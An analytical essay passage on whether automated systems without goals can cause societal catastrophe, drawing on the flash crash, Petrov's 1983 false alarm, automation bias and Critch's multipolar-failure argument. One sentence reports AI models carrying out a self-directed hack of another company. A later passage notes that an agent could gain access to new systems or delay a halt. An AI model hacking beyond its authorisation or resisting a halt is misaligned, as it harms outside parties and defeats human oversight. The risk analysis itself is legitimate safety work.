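A firm's capital limits how much the firm can pay, but it limits the harm only if the firm itself suffers that harm. Boeing's capital did not limit how many people died because of MCAS, and most of the computers that crashed in the 2024 CrowdStrike outage belonged to the company's customers. If a system does damage worth *L* and its owner has capital of *K*, outsiders must bear at least *L* − *K*.

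Owners also have too little reason to be careful, because they cannot lose more than the firm's capital. Suppose a firm with $100 million of capital runs a system that has a 1% chance of doing $1 billion of damage to other people. A check that removes the risk costs $2 million. The check prevents an expected loss of $10 million, but only $1 million of that would fall on the owners. A firm that considers only its own money would skip the check. Knight neglected its checks even though most of the risk was its own.

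Automated systems differ even more in what they can affect than in how much capital they control. In *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green point out that nuclear forces have for decades used automation that, like SMARS, follows if-then rules written by hand. In 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system falsely reported, with the highest level of confidence, that five American missiles had been launched. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, thought the odds of a real attack were about even but reported a malfunction to his superiors. The warning system had a very narrow task and no goal, but its false report could have led to nuclear war if people had believed it.

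The system only gave warnings and left the decision to a person, but people don't always question a machine as Petrov did. Early in the Iraq War in 2003, operators of American Patriot air-defence missiles shot down two friendly aircraft. They had the final say over firing, but they trusted incorrect signals from their automated radar. Horowitz and colleagues call this automation bias.

Some governments may also want to rely less on people. The Soviet Union reportedly built a semi-automated system called Perimeter to ensure retaliation if an American attack killed the country's leaders. Accounts of how it worked differ. Horowitz and colleagues expect countries to accept riskier automation if they fear losing their ability to strike back. They also think automation, used well, could prevent accidents and give leaders more time to decide, so the danger depends heavily on where a country uses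 it.

Bounded services do have a more limited reach than agents, however. SMARS could use only the connections that Knight had given it, whereas an agent may find new ones. ABC News reports that earlier in 2026 OpenAI's models carried out a self-directed hack of another company, Hugging Face, which a router would not have done however badly it malfunctioned.

An off switch helps only if someone uses it before the damage becomes irreversible. Knight could sell the shares it had mistakenly bought, though at a loss, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch. Horowitz and colleagues warn that automation can leave people with less time to intervene and less chance to see what is happening.

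People may also hesitate to switch off a system they depend on. Knight's customers could send their orders to another broker for a day, but a city can't easily switch to another supply of electricity or water. An operator who suspects a fault in such a system may have to choose between shutting it down, which will cause harm, and leaving it running, which might.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

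Several bounded programs can together cause a failure even if each works as intended. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about 36 minutes. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, investigated the crash together. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes their findings at length.

At 2:32 p.m. in New York, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500, so an investor who owns shares can sell E-minis to protect against a fall in the market. The company's program aimed to keep its sales at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

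This program was bounded by any ordinary standard. It had a total quantity to sell and a limit on how fast to sell it, and nothing in the official findings suggests it broke either. But the speed limit depended on how much everyone else traded. High-frequency traders, whose programs may hold a contract for only seconds, bought contracts and quickly resold them to each other. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the official report, which calls this a "hot potato" effect. In one 14-second stretch, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

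The resales raised the trading volume, and the higher volume made the program sell faster. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) describes this loop as the cause of the crash. A simplified example shows how it works. Suppose other people trade 10,000 contracts a minute for their own reasons, and each contract the program sells changes hands *n* times within the minute, including the first sale. Then:

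sales in the next minute = 0.09 × (10,000 + *n* × sales in this minute)

| Times each contract changes hands | Rate at which the program's sales settle |
|---|---|
| 1 | 989 a minute |
| 6 | 1,957 a minute |
| 10 | 9,000 a minute |
| 12 | They never settle, and grow by at least 8% every minute |

The real program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, or about 2,700 a minute. The example leaves out a great deal, including how falling prices affect buyers, but it shows that the same 9% rule can be harmless or lead to runaway selling, depending on what other firms' programs do. The mutual fund company could not have discovered this by testing only its own program.

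By 2:45, offers to buy the E-mini had fallen to less than 1% of their level that morning. Traders who had bought E-minis were selling shares to balance their positions, which spread the fall to the stock market. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) concluded that there was "no one culprit".

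An automatic safeguard at the futures exchange then paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and began to recover, although some individual shares kept falling for a while. The pause was an enforced bound on the whole E-mini market, and it worked where a limit on one seller had not. The stock market also had wider safeguards, but none were triggered, according to the official findings quoted in Benzinga's *SEC Report*.

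Kirilenko and colleagues examined every trade in the E-mini that day and on the three days before, and found that the high-frequency traders followed the same pattern during the crash as before it. Together, these traders and the slower market makers never held more than about 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000. This suggests that the programs could cause a crash while behaving much as they did on any other day.

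In 2015, American prosecutors complicated the official account by charging a British trader, Navinder Singh Sarao, with manipulating the market by placing large orders that he planned to cancel. The CFTC considered him at least significantly responsible for the imbalance between buyers and sellers. If so, deliberate manipulation contributed to the crash, though his orders could hardly have moved the market so far if many other people's programs had not reacted. The SEC Historical Society quotes the regulators' more general finding that a large automated sale can cause extreme price movements when markets are under stress, especially if the program ignores prices.

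Programs can also fail together because they are alike. In 2007, a software fault disabled navigation and some communications on eight American F-22 fighters as they crossed the international date line. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that a single unusual input could cause many similar AI agents to make the same mistake at once. People watching the agents might take the shared mistake for agreement and feel reassured.

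### Critch's argument about processes

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, argues that even human extinction could come about without any single person or machine being responsible. He focuses on processes that tend to continue regardless of who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it hardly matters who walks in front.

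In Critch's main story, companies use AI to manage their staff, and those that don't automate fall behind. The automated companies increasingly trade with each other, too fast for regulators or even their own boards to follow. They keep raising production and gradually use up things that people need, such as farmland and drinking water. By the time people understand the danger, they depend too heavily on the companies to stop them.

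Critch retells the story twice, once with engineers losing their jobs before managers and once with banks that keep up, and it ends the same way each time. The common cause is competitive pressure. He concludes that fixing or shutting down one system might not be enough, because another would take over its role, and that people may also need to reduce the pressure. The trading firms that skipped checks to save time were under a milder version of this pressure.

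Other AI researchers objected that the companies' systems must be badly designed in the ordinary sense, because an AI manager that served its shareholders well would warn them and not let them run out of water. Critch replied that a board might tell its AI manager to stop consulting it, because rivals that skipped consultations would move faster. This explains fairly well how boards could gradually lose control, but less well why they would fail to reach an agreement once their own survival was at stake.

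Critch's story also only partly supports the idea that systems without goals could cause a catastrophe. His automated companies plan, negotiate and try to produce as much as they can, so the story contains many agents, even though none of them aims for the outcome. The programs in the flash crash were much simpler and more like Knight's router, but the crash was over in about half an hour.

### What a catastrophe without goals would require

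Here, a catastrophe for society means the deaths of a large part of a country's population, or the loss for years of something people can't live without. A failure in a system without goals would probably have to meet all five conditions below to cause one.

| Condition | Knight's router, 2012 | Flash crash, 2010 | Soviet false alarm, 1983 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fault or a dangerous interaction gets past the checks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
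| The system can affect something vital to many people | No, it could only trade shares | Partly, since it disrupted a whole market | Yes, if people acted on the warning |
| The harm grows faster than anyone can stop it | Partly, since Knight came close to collapse | Partly, until the automatic pause | No, Petrov reported a malfunction in time |
| Most of the harm falls on outsiders | No, Knight's owners bore most of the loss | Yes | It would have |
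| People cannot undo the harm or recover from it | No, prices recovered within a day | No, most prices recovered within the hour | It would have been irreversible |

Knight fully met only the condition about checks and partly met the one about speed. The false alarm came much closer to a catastrophe, although its software did far less than SMARS. The software only sent out a wrong message, and the danger came from the weapons that could have been launched in response. A simple program can therefore contribute to a catastrophe if people connect it to something dangerous enough and act on its output without question.

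It is hard to say how likely this is. All the conditions must hold at once, and people who build nuclear weapons or power grids are usually more careful than Knight was. But the conditions are not independent. A firm under pressure to act quickly may give a system wider access and also remove the pauses that would let someone stop it.

A capable agent could bring about some of these conditions by itself, for example by gaining access to new systems or delaying a halt. A system without goals depends on people to create those conditions, usually well in advance, which gives other people a chance to notice and object. The defender is right that this makes agents more dangerous in an important way. But Knight's capital and the router's narrow reach limited the loss, and neither limit came from the router's lack of a goal. A different system without goals could lack both.
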